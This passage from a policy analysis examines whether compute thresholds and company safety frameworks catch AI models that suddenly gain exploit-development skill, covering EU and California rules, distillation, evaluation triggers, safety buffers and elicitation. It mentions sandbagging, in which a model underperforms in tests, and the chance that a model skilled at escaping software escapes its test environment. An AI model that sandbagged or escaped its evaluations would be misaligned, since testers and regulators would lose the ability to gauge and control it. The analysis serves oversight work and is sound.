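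Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objects to regulating model by model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing the duties on companies that spend very large sums on AI development. How a company uses models internally and protects its secrets can create risks whether or not a particular training run crossed a compute threshold.

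Mythos Preview, which made the biggest known jump in exploit development, was probably above both compute lines, so the filter would have selected it. This is only modest evidence for the filter, because anyone asked in early 2026 which companies were most likely to produce such a model would have named Anthropic, even without a FLOP count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would also have covered the model, and might have worked better during the 42 days of internal use, because the company's duties under it would not have depended on a release.

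The case also supports Hooker's claim that compute is a poor measure of risk among models above the threshold. If Opus 4.6 was over 10^25 FLOP, as seems very likely, the EU's compute rule treated it and Mythos Preview identically, despite the huge gap between them in exploit development. This doesn't undermine the case for using compute as a first filter, but it is a serious problem for a law that doesn't also require a demanding test of the models that filter catches. SB 53 comes fairly close to lacking such a test for exploit development, since it lets the developer choose the test.

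Hooker is also right about computation after training. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit in the AI Security Institute's network test. A better-funded attacker could presumably have got more out of the same model with no change in its training compute. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide that such a model should be tested, but not to decide how much effort the testers should put in.

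One of Hooker's criticisms, that the 10^26 FLOP threshold looked irrelevant, is out of date. Hardly any model came near it in 2024, but training runs have since exceeded it, and the more likely problem now is that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. The Commission can raise its own threshold. In California, the Department of Technology will advise on the definitions every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can change them.

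Mythos Preview doesn't show how often a dangerous model will fall below the compute threshold, which is the most important part of the dispute. By all indications it was one of the largest models of its time, so a compute threshold was always likely to cover it. Hooker's main worry is about small models.

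## Can a dangerous skill appear in a model below the compute line?

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, models learned nearly everything in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training then took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now have other ways to improve a model, and some can greatly improve one skill.

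### How skill can rise while counted compute hardly does

The most direct way for a dangerous skill to appear in a model below the compute line is further training on one kind of task. The developer has a pre-trained model practise the task and rewards it for succeeding. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero in early 2025, and the model's score on a US mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

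Further training also helps with security work. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models generally did worse than Anthropic's Opus on harder programs. The exception was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched Opus throughout even though it has the same base model as the earlier GLM-5. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

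A user can also use more computation each time the model runs, by letting it think for longer or try again. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on recent Chrome flaws roughly doubled when OpenAI loosened the limits on each attempt, with no change in its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the rescinded US one both leave out computation at the time of use. It suggests that a skill that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts, though these figures are illustrative, not measured.

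The software around a model also affects what the model can do, since it determines which tools the model can use and what happens after a failed attempt. In Iozzo's tests, good software closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus. GPT-5.5 completed attacks on *ExploitBench* only when it ran inside OpenAI's own software.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the answers of its much larger R1, and the small model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics contest. It scored 47% when DeepSeek had it practise on its own instead. Epoch AI notes that compute rules typically don't count the computation that went into the stronger model, although the EU does count the computation used to generate artificial training text.

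Distillation may have improved the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but nobody has shown that it did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the model matched leading US models in two security evaluations. Researchers at Graphistry, which ran one of the evaluations, suggested that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

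Finally, training becomes more efficient every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a skill first takes 10^26 FLOP, a developer could produce it with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at a factor of 3, or in less than seven months at a factor of 60. These estimates concern general ability, and the rate for hacking could be quite different.

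Regulators may also have the wrong figure for a model's compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' reports, without an independent technical way to check them.

### The EU's one-third rule

Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone then trains it further on security work, using 1% as much compute, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 9% below the EU threshold of 10^25.

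An extra 1% of compute may not be enough for a large gain in hacking, and the best-measured examples used more. But with about 8% more compute than its predecessor, Google's Minerva scored nearly four times as high in mathematics when each model gave one answer per question. An extra 8% would bring the model in this example to 9.72 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

The legal consequences depend on who does the further training. If the original developer does it, or pays someone else to, the result is still the same model under EU law, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The developer adds the new compute to the old total, which can grow by about 11% before it reaches the threshold.

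A separate company can use much more compute to modify the model without taking on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, that limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 9 × 10^24), and the modifier has used only 3% of it. It therefore has no duty under these rules to test whether the model has become better at hacking. The original developer has no such duty either, because its model was below the threshold.

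By the same rule, the modifier could use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, even though the two rounds of training would then total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer would have crossed the threshold by doing the same training itself.

The result changes if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took. The law firm Freshfields says the limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The base model in the example doesn't have systemic risk, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the modifier has exceeded. The modifier therefore becomes a provider, but only of an ordinary general-purpose model. Its duties cover only the modification and mainly concern documentation and copyright, so it still doesn't have to run a hacking test.

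The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission also has the power to designate smaller models.

### What small models can do

The best-known evidence on small models comes from AISLE, which tested them in April 2026 on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE gave eight models the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function does and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

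The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to recognise. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, was the only one of the eight models to work out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B had done well on FreeBSD but classified the OpenBSD code as sound.

Many of the models also raised false alarms. After a reader objected that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times each on the flawed and corrected versions. All six found the real flaw every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b always classed the corrected code as safe. Three models got the corrected code wrong in every run.

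The main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AISLE gave the models the code to examine and hints about the kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had to search much more code without that help. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not cover the whole process, but expects that a well-designed system could narrow the search before a small model examines the code.

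AISLE later built a simple system to test this. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the system scanned entire codebases and detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The system also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These results answer much of the objection for vulnerability discovery, but AISLE's business is building such systems, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the software around it.

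AISLE's test is much weaker evidence about exploit development, the skill that jumped in 2026. AISLE prompted the models for ways to attack the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible approaches, but did not have them build or run an attack. None of the answers included the step that made Mythos Preview's exploit work. Lawfare describes a similar pattern in an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws.

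Most of these models are probably below the EU threshold. A common estimate of pre-training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training text. The table shows this estimate for three models in AISLE's tests and for GLM-5, based on their developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used at a time | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
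|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% |

GPT-OSS-20b must be far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To reach it with 3.6 billion parameters, OpenAI would have had to train the model on about 460 trillion tokens, nearly 13 times as many as were used to train Qwen3.

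### An open-weight model that completes attacks

GLM-5.3 is a more serious case than AISLE's small models because it can build working exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which the model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page would have lost a file from their computer without clicking anything.

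Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and the work of building a realistic environment. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, but those attacks failed.

This was easier than starting with no information, because a published fix reveals a lot about the flaw. But it was harder in one way than Anthropic's Firefox test, which left out the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

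Anthropic also tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but the finding is consistent with that of the US government's CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

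GLM-5.3 may or may not be below the EU threshold. If Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5, it could have added about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP without crossing the threshold, nearly half the compute used to train GLM-5. That much further training is quite possible, since Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models in reasoning was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Z.ai may also have used a larger base model.

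California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more than 14 times the compute estimate for GLM-5, so GLM-5.3 is probably below it. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model can be good at exploit development while staying under California's threshold, but only suggestive evidence that it can do so under the EU's.

### Does the frontier give enough warning?

A defender of compute thresholds could accept all of this and reply that the largest models usually get there first. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. If so, testing those models also gives warning of what smaller ones will be able to do later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the interval "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

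Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. AISI and CAISI each compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general scores in December.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Months behind |
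|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 |

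Estimates of the gap in cyber ability range from four to seven months. The gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned in its report that these results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. GLM-5.3 is the first real evidence. Z.ai released it in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it has the same kind of skill, though it may not have reached the same level. The best closed models six to seven months before August were still weaker than Mythos Preview. However, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted that six-to-seven-month lag back from late October, which would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview.

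All these figures compare closed models with open ones, which are not necessarily small. The lag before a skill reaches models below 10^25 FLOP is harder to estimate. If Mythos Preview took 10^26 FLOP, Barnett's range of efficiency gains implies a lag of between seven months and about two years. The lag would be longer if Mythos Preview used more compute, and shorter if developers of smaller models relied on distillation or specialised training.

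The warning was useful in 2026. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But Anthropic gave the partners that head start voluntarily, and a compute threshold alone would not have required it.

The reply also depends on smaller developers following the same path as the largest ones. AlphaFold 2 shows that a specialised system can lead its field with little compute. A company that found a much better way to train models for exploit development could do the same, and tests of the largest general models would then give no warning.

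CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are weak evidence that skills can spread at different speeds. The model was four months behind in cyber ability and six months behind overall, so a forecast of its cyber ability based on its general ability would have been two months late. A difference that small could easily be due to the choice of tests.

Even with an accurate warning, nobody knows which smaller model will acquire the skill, and the warning does not create an obligation for its developer to look for it. AISI and CAISI test leading open-weight models, but AISI had to wait until Kimi K3's weights were public to test it on the same basis as the others. Once weights are public, a bad result can no longer prevent the release, and nobody can recall the copies. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it worked on safety controls, but that was the company's own decision.

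Attackers are already using inexpensive models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine widely available hacking software, originally designed to test an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. AISI reports that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

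The NCSC's report is only weak evidence that small models have caught up in exploit development. The agency said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. The report mostly describes attacks becoming faster, more persistent and larger in scale, which attackers can achieve with better software and cheaper computation without anyone training a larger model.

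## Do company safety frameworks name the right domains and test often enough?

A law that selects models by training compute leaves smaller models to their developers' judgement. Leading developers explain how they will exercise this judgement in frontier safety frameworks, their public policies for testing their strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. A framework can set a threshold for hacking ability itself, whatever the model's size.

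The largest measured gains in exploit development in 2026 came from models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, which used that freedom differently. OpenAI had set two cyber thresholds by April 2025. Anthropic's main policy still had none in April 2026, when the company decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale because of its hacking capabilities.

### Which dangers the companies name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

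Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that has limited the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by automating the "discovery and exploitation" of flaws that are useful in real attacks. A model is Critical if, with the right tools and no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

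These descriptions capture the danger much more directly than a compute figure does, but they leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. People could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" or what makes a target "hardened". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's top management decides.

The wording also combines finding flaws with exploiting them, though a model can have one skill without the other. Suppose a model could turn almost any published security fix into an attack but could not find new flaws. It would not clearly automate "discovery and exploitation", and it would have no zero-days to exploit. This is realistic, since GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from fixes Mozilla had already published. OpenAI could still rate such a model High if it carried out whole operations, but a developer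 that wanted to avoid the rating could argue against it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Its upper two tiers of cyber ability closely match High and Critical in the company's separate *Preparedness Framework*. It applies only to models that those laws cover, so it depends on their compute thresholds, while the *Preparedness Framework* does not.

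Anthropic has changed its list of dangers more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also covers AI systems that might sabotage important work.

| Framework | Domains with thresholds or tiers | Cyber threshold | What triggers testing or analysis | Required response |
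|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | None; cyber operations are under "ongoing assessment" | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Stronger safeguards in the listed domains; nothing fixed for cyber |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable | Planned safeguards in the listed domains; nothing fixed for cyber |
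| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack | The release of a frontier model, a big advance in an internal agent, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
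| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Tiers 2 and 3, close to High and Critical | The release of a model that the laws cover | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |

The lists differ partly because some dangers are hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list for further research in 2025, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The law also influences what companies cover. Neither company's main policy sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI's legal framework includes it but describes the company's approach as exploratory.

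### What Anthropic's policy said about hacking

Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as the only ability that needed serious investigation but had no threshold yet. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialised tests and consider giving access to strong cyber models in stages. But it allowed itself to run the tests before or after release, and a test after release is too late to catch a jump.

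Anthropic said it had not set a threshold because it was unclear where to set one and which safeguards should follow. It added that by the time models had the ability, their value to defenders might have made stronger safeguards unnecessary. Project Glasswing later showed that the models were valuable to defenders. However, a company can give defenders a head start only if it notices the new skill and controls who gets the model, which is a reason to set a threshold that leads to staged access.

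Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the policy and dropped the earlier entry on cyber operations. Two of its four thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, one concerned sabotage by AI systems, and one concerned automated research. The new version took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

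Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the previous version on 2 April and was in force when the company announced Mythos Preview five days later. Anthropic's record of changes shows no new cyber threshold in that version or in 3.2, 3.3 or 3.4. The policy therefore had no formal threshold for the cyber capability that led the company to restrict the model.

Another Anthropic document may have contained one. The policy leaves legal definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, to separate compliance frameworks, and SB 53 covers some cyberattacks. Still, Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what the model could do.

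The policy allowed such decisions. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explains that it remains free to pause development, or take similar measures, whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.0 already allowed this, and the new wording only made it clearer.

### What this means for if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The company can make the promise before it has a valuable new product to sell, and outsiders can later check whether it kept its word. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

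Version 3.0 weakened this kind of promise even for the dangers it names. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious, but it applies less well to deciding who may use a finished model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, for example, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

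Anthropic's decision not to put the model on general sale is only weak evidence that a careful company can do without a formal threshold, because it is one good decision by one company. Anthropic did find the danger through open-ended testing and act on it, and a threshold written in 2025 might have described the wrong skill. But if Anthropic had put the model on general sale, the model's hacking skills alone would not have put the company in breach of its policy, and outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a promise.

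OpenAI's High threshold would probably have allowed Anthropic's Project Glasswing, because OpenAI accepts limiting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard for a High model, and Glasswing worked in roughly that way. But the threshold would have made safeguards mandatory, and not only for the release. OpenAI requires stronger protection against theft for a model that is High for cybersecurity, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

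The Critical threshold had a different weakness. Its definition was fairly detailed, but OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would require, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when OpenAI already had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision of the framework as future work.

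Anthropic appears to have relied on its own judgement again in November, when it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Outsiders can check the date, but they would need a threshold to know what result should satisfy him.

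### When a company has to test again

An evaluation trigger is an event that requires a developer to repeat its tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company changed this to testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, whichever came first.

Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of training compute. If better methods make a model perform as though its developer had used four times as much compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the number of operations is unchanged. This solves part of the problem with legal compute thresholds, which ignore better training methods. Anthropic also made six months of improvements after the main training a separate trigger for testing, because it had no good way to measure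 their effect.

Effective compute can still hide a jump in one domain. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the main training with a weighted combination of tests in areas such as coding and science. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the pace in an example from version 3.4, seven months of progress is a 3.6-fold rise. But if a model jumps seven months ahead in hacking alone, and hacking tests have a fifth of the weight, the combined measure moves ahead by only 1.4 months, or about 1.3-fold, which is far below the fourfold trigger.

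Under version 2.2, a model below the trigger needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asked for it. An alert officer could have caught the jump in this example by asking for more tests, but the rule would not have required them.

Later versions of Anthropic's framework dropped the fourfold compute figure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It does not put a number on "significantly". This standard is more flexible than a multiple of compute because Anthropic can take a surprising skill into account, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company failed to publish a required analysis.

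The rule for models that only Anthropic's staff use is narrower. Under version 3.4, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A large gain in hacking doesn't trigger that duty by itself. This omission is important because Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the announcement.

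OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent for internal use that is a substantial advance on earlier systems. For hacking, these triggers are better than a fixed schedule, because no new frontier model can reach customers untested.

The frameworks are weakest on smaller changes to existing models. OpenAI's covers an updated or distilled model if its abilities have risen unexpectedly sharply, but somebody has to notice the rise first. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a big gain. Further training on security work is one of the most likely ways to produce a domain jump, so the developer should treat such training as sufficient reason to suspect one.

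By late September 2026, OpenAI wanted to move the trigger earlier still. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company was still developing a framework to formalise this.

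### How long a safety buffer lasts

The first version of Anthropic's policy also required a safety buffer, meaning that tests had to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in scale away from the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict buffers confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

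The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it warned that it might need numerical predictions in future. It replaced the sixfold requirement with informal forecasts. The assumption of smooth improvement looks much weaker after a year in which Firefox exploits went from almost never working to usually working in one model release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of relevant abilities changing suddenly with scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

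If a company set its alarm six months of normal progress below the dangerous level, a hypothetical figure not taken from any company's policy, a seven-month jump could carry a model past both the alarm and the dangerous level in one release. Seven months is Epoch AI's estimate of the jump for Mythos Preview. The estimate's 90% interval extends to 13 months, so even a one-year buffer might not have been enough.

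The amount of change in six months can also differ greatly between tests. Simulated takings in SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, doubled every 1.1 months at first and every 0.7 months later. At the faster rate, they would double about 8.6 times in six months, a rise of about 380 times.

| Doubling time | Rise in six months | Rise in seven months | Time to use up a sixfold margin |
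|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 months | 44 times | 82 times | 2.8 months |
| 0.7 months | 380 times | 1,024 times | 1.8 months |

A developer that wanted six months' warning on such a test would have to raise the alarm when the model could steal 1/380 of the amount the developer considered dangerous. At that level, a single small contract might determine whether the alarm is raised. The amount a model can steal is unusually volatile, but other measures have the same problem. A margin in points or multiples gives useful warning only if the developer knows how fast the score is rising.

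The original buffer was a sixfold increase in scale, so how long it lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. At ninefold a year, it lasts nearly ten months. If the developer waits for a fourfold rise before testing again, about seven and a half of those months pass between tests. Just before the next test, only a little over two months of the buffer remain, so a seven-month jump would exceed it.

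A developer that tests on a schedule therefore needs a buffer that covers both the ordinary progress between tests and the largest plausible jump. If it tests every six months and a jump could equal seven months of progress, the buffer has to be 13 months. A buffer that large would probably put every leading model above the alarm threshold. OpenAI came close to this position in December 2025, when it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

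A developer needs a much smaller buffer if it tests every model before anyone uses it and is willing to delay that use. If a model turns out to be far past the dangerous level, the developer can hold it back while building the safeguards. The buffer matters more once staff are using the model or when commercial pressure makes waiting difficult.

Testing only on a fixed schedule is poorly suited to how quickly companies now put models to use. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to outside partners in 42 days. If a developer tests every six months, regardless of when it releases models, the chance that a test begins in a given 42-day period is about 23%. Testing every three months raises that to 46%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month to complete the tests and reach a decision. A month-long test would have to begin in the first 12 days to finish within the 42, and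 the chance of that is only about 7% with a six-month schedule.

Testing more often can make each round less thorough. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 because the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. One set of tests had also finished three days late because the team wanted to draw out more of the model's ability. A sensible compromise would be to run a short, automated cyber test on every new version and investigate thoroughly when the result is surprising. OpenAI's framework also has two stages, with automated tests before each covered release and "deep dives" by experts when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

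### Why a test on schedule can still miss

A test run at the right time can still miss a jump, for example if the benchmark is saturated. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic used from Cybench, so a much stronger model could not have scored any higher.

Even just below a test's maximum score, small differences can reflect large gains in capability. In the formula behind Epoch AI's capability index, a rise from 98% to 99.5% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 80%. On a test of 35 tasks, one task is worth nearly three percentage points, so random variation could easily hide the difference between 98% and 99.5%.

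A test can also saturate between one evaluation and the next. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking puzzle, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Another 49-point gain would exceed the maximum score.

Developers can respond by writing harder tests. Astra scored 39% on OpenAI's new test of recent Chrome flaws, so the test can still measure a further jump, but somebody has to keep collecting recent flaws for it.

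Another response is to change what happens when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI uses some tests only to rule out a threshold. A low score is evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. When OpenAI could not rule out a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the same rule for weapons and AI research, but not for hacking.

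This is a good rule because a saturated test leads to more caution instead of false reassurance. It works less well once every new model is above the threshold. If OpenAI treats all its leading models as High, that rating can't distinguish an ordinary improvement from a jump. Only the tests for Critical can, if they are difficult enough.

Weak elicitation is another cause. A model may score low because testers gave it too little time, inadequate tools or too few attempts. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which lets it try several times and keeps the best answer.

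Test limits still had a large effect on results in 2026. Looser limits on each attempt roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on recent Chrome flaws. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose a model fails all 50 of its independent attempts at an attack. Its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 50. An attacker who made another 50 attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test meant to rule out a dangerous skill therefore needs at least as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make.

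Anthropic's original policy set the effort for elicitation at 1% of compute. The company later replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it expected from an attacker. Under version 2.2, testers had to use models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to allow for an attacker who adds tools or further training. OpenAI similarly tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software around it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could.

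OpenAI also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and reviews its tests when elicitation improves. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after release, even if the model hasn't changed. The company may then have to add safeguards to a product people already use.

OpenAI's framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. Giving the model more attempts won't necessarily solve this, because it may underperform every time. OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes the behaviour or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

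Finally, testers may examine a checkpoint from too early in training. For example, the AI Security Institute's first results for Mythos Preview understated the ability of the version that Anthropic gave its partners.

Testing only the finished model avoids this mistake, but until then the company's staff work with an untested one. Testing more than once addresses both problems. OpenAI's framework requires the company to apply the same process to a suitable checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example, in which an early assessment suggested that Astra might be Critical and further tests led to that designation on 1 September.

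Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally, although its August report describes this review as part of its misalignment work. Extending the review to cover exploit development would move that test weeks earlier. Anthropic would then need a secure environment for the test, since a model that is good at escaping from other software may also be able to escape from the test.

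## What happened when a model crossed OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold?

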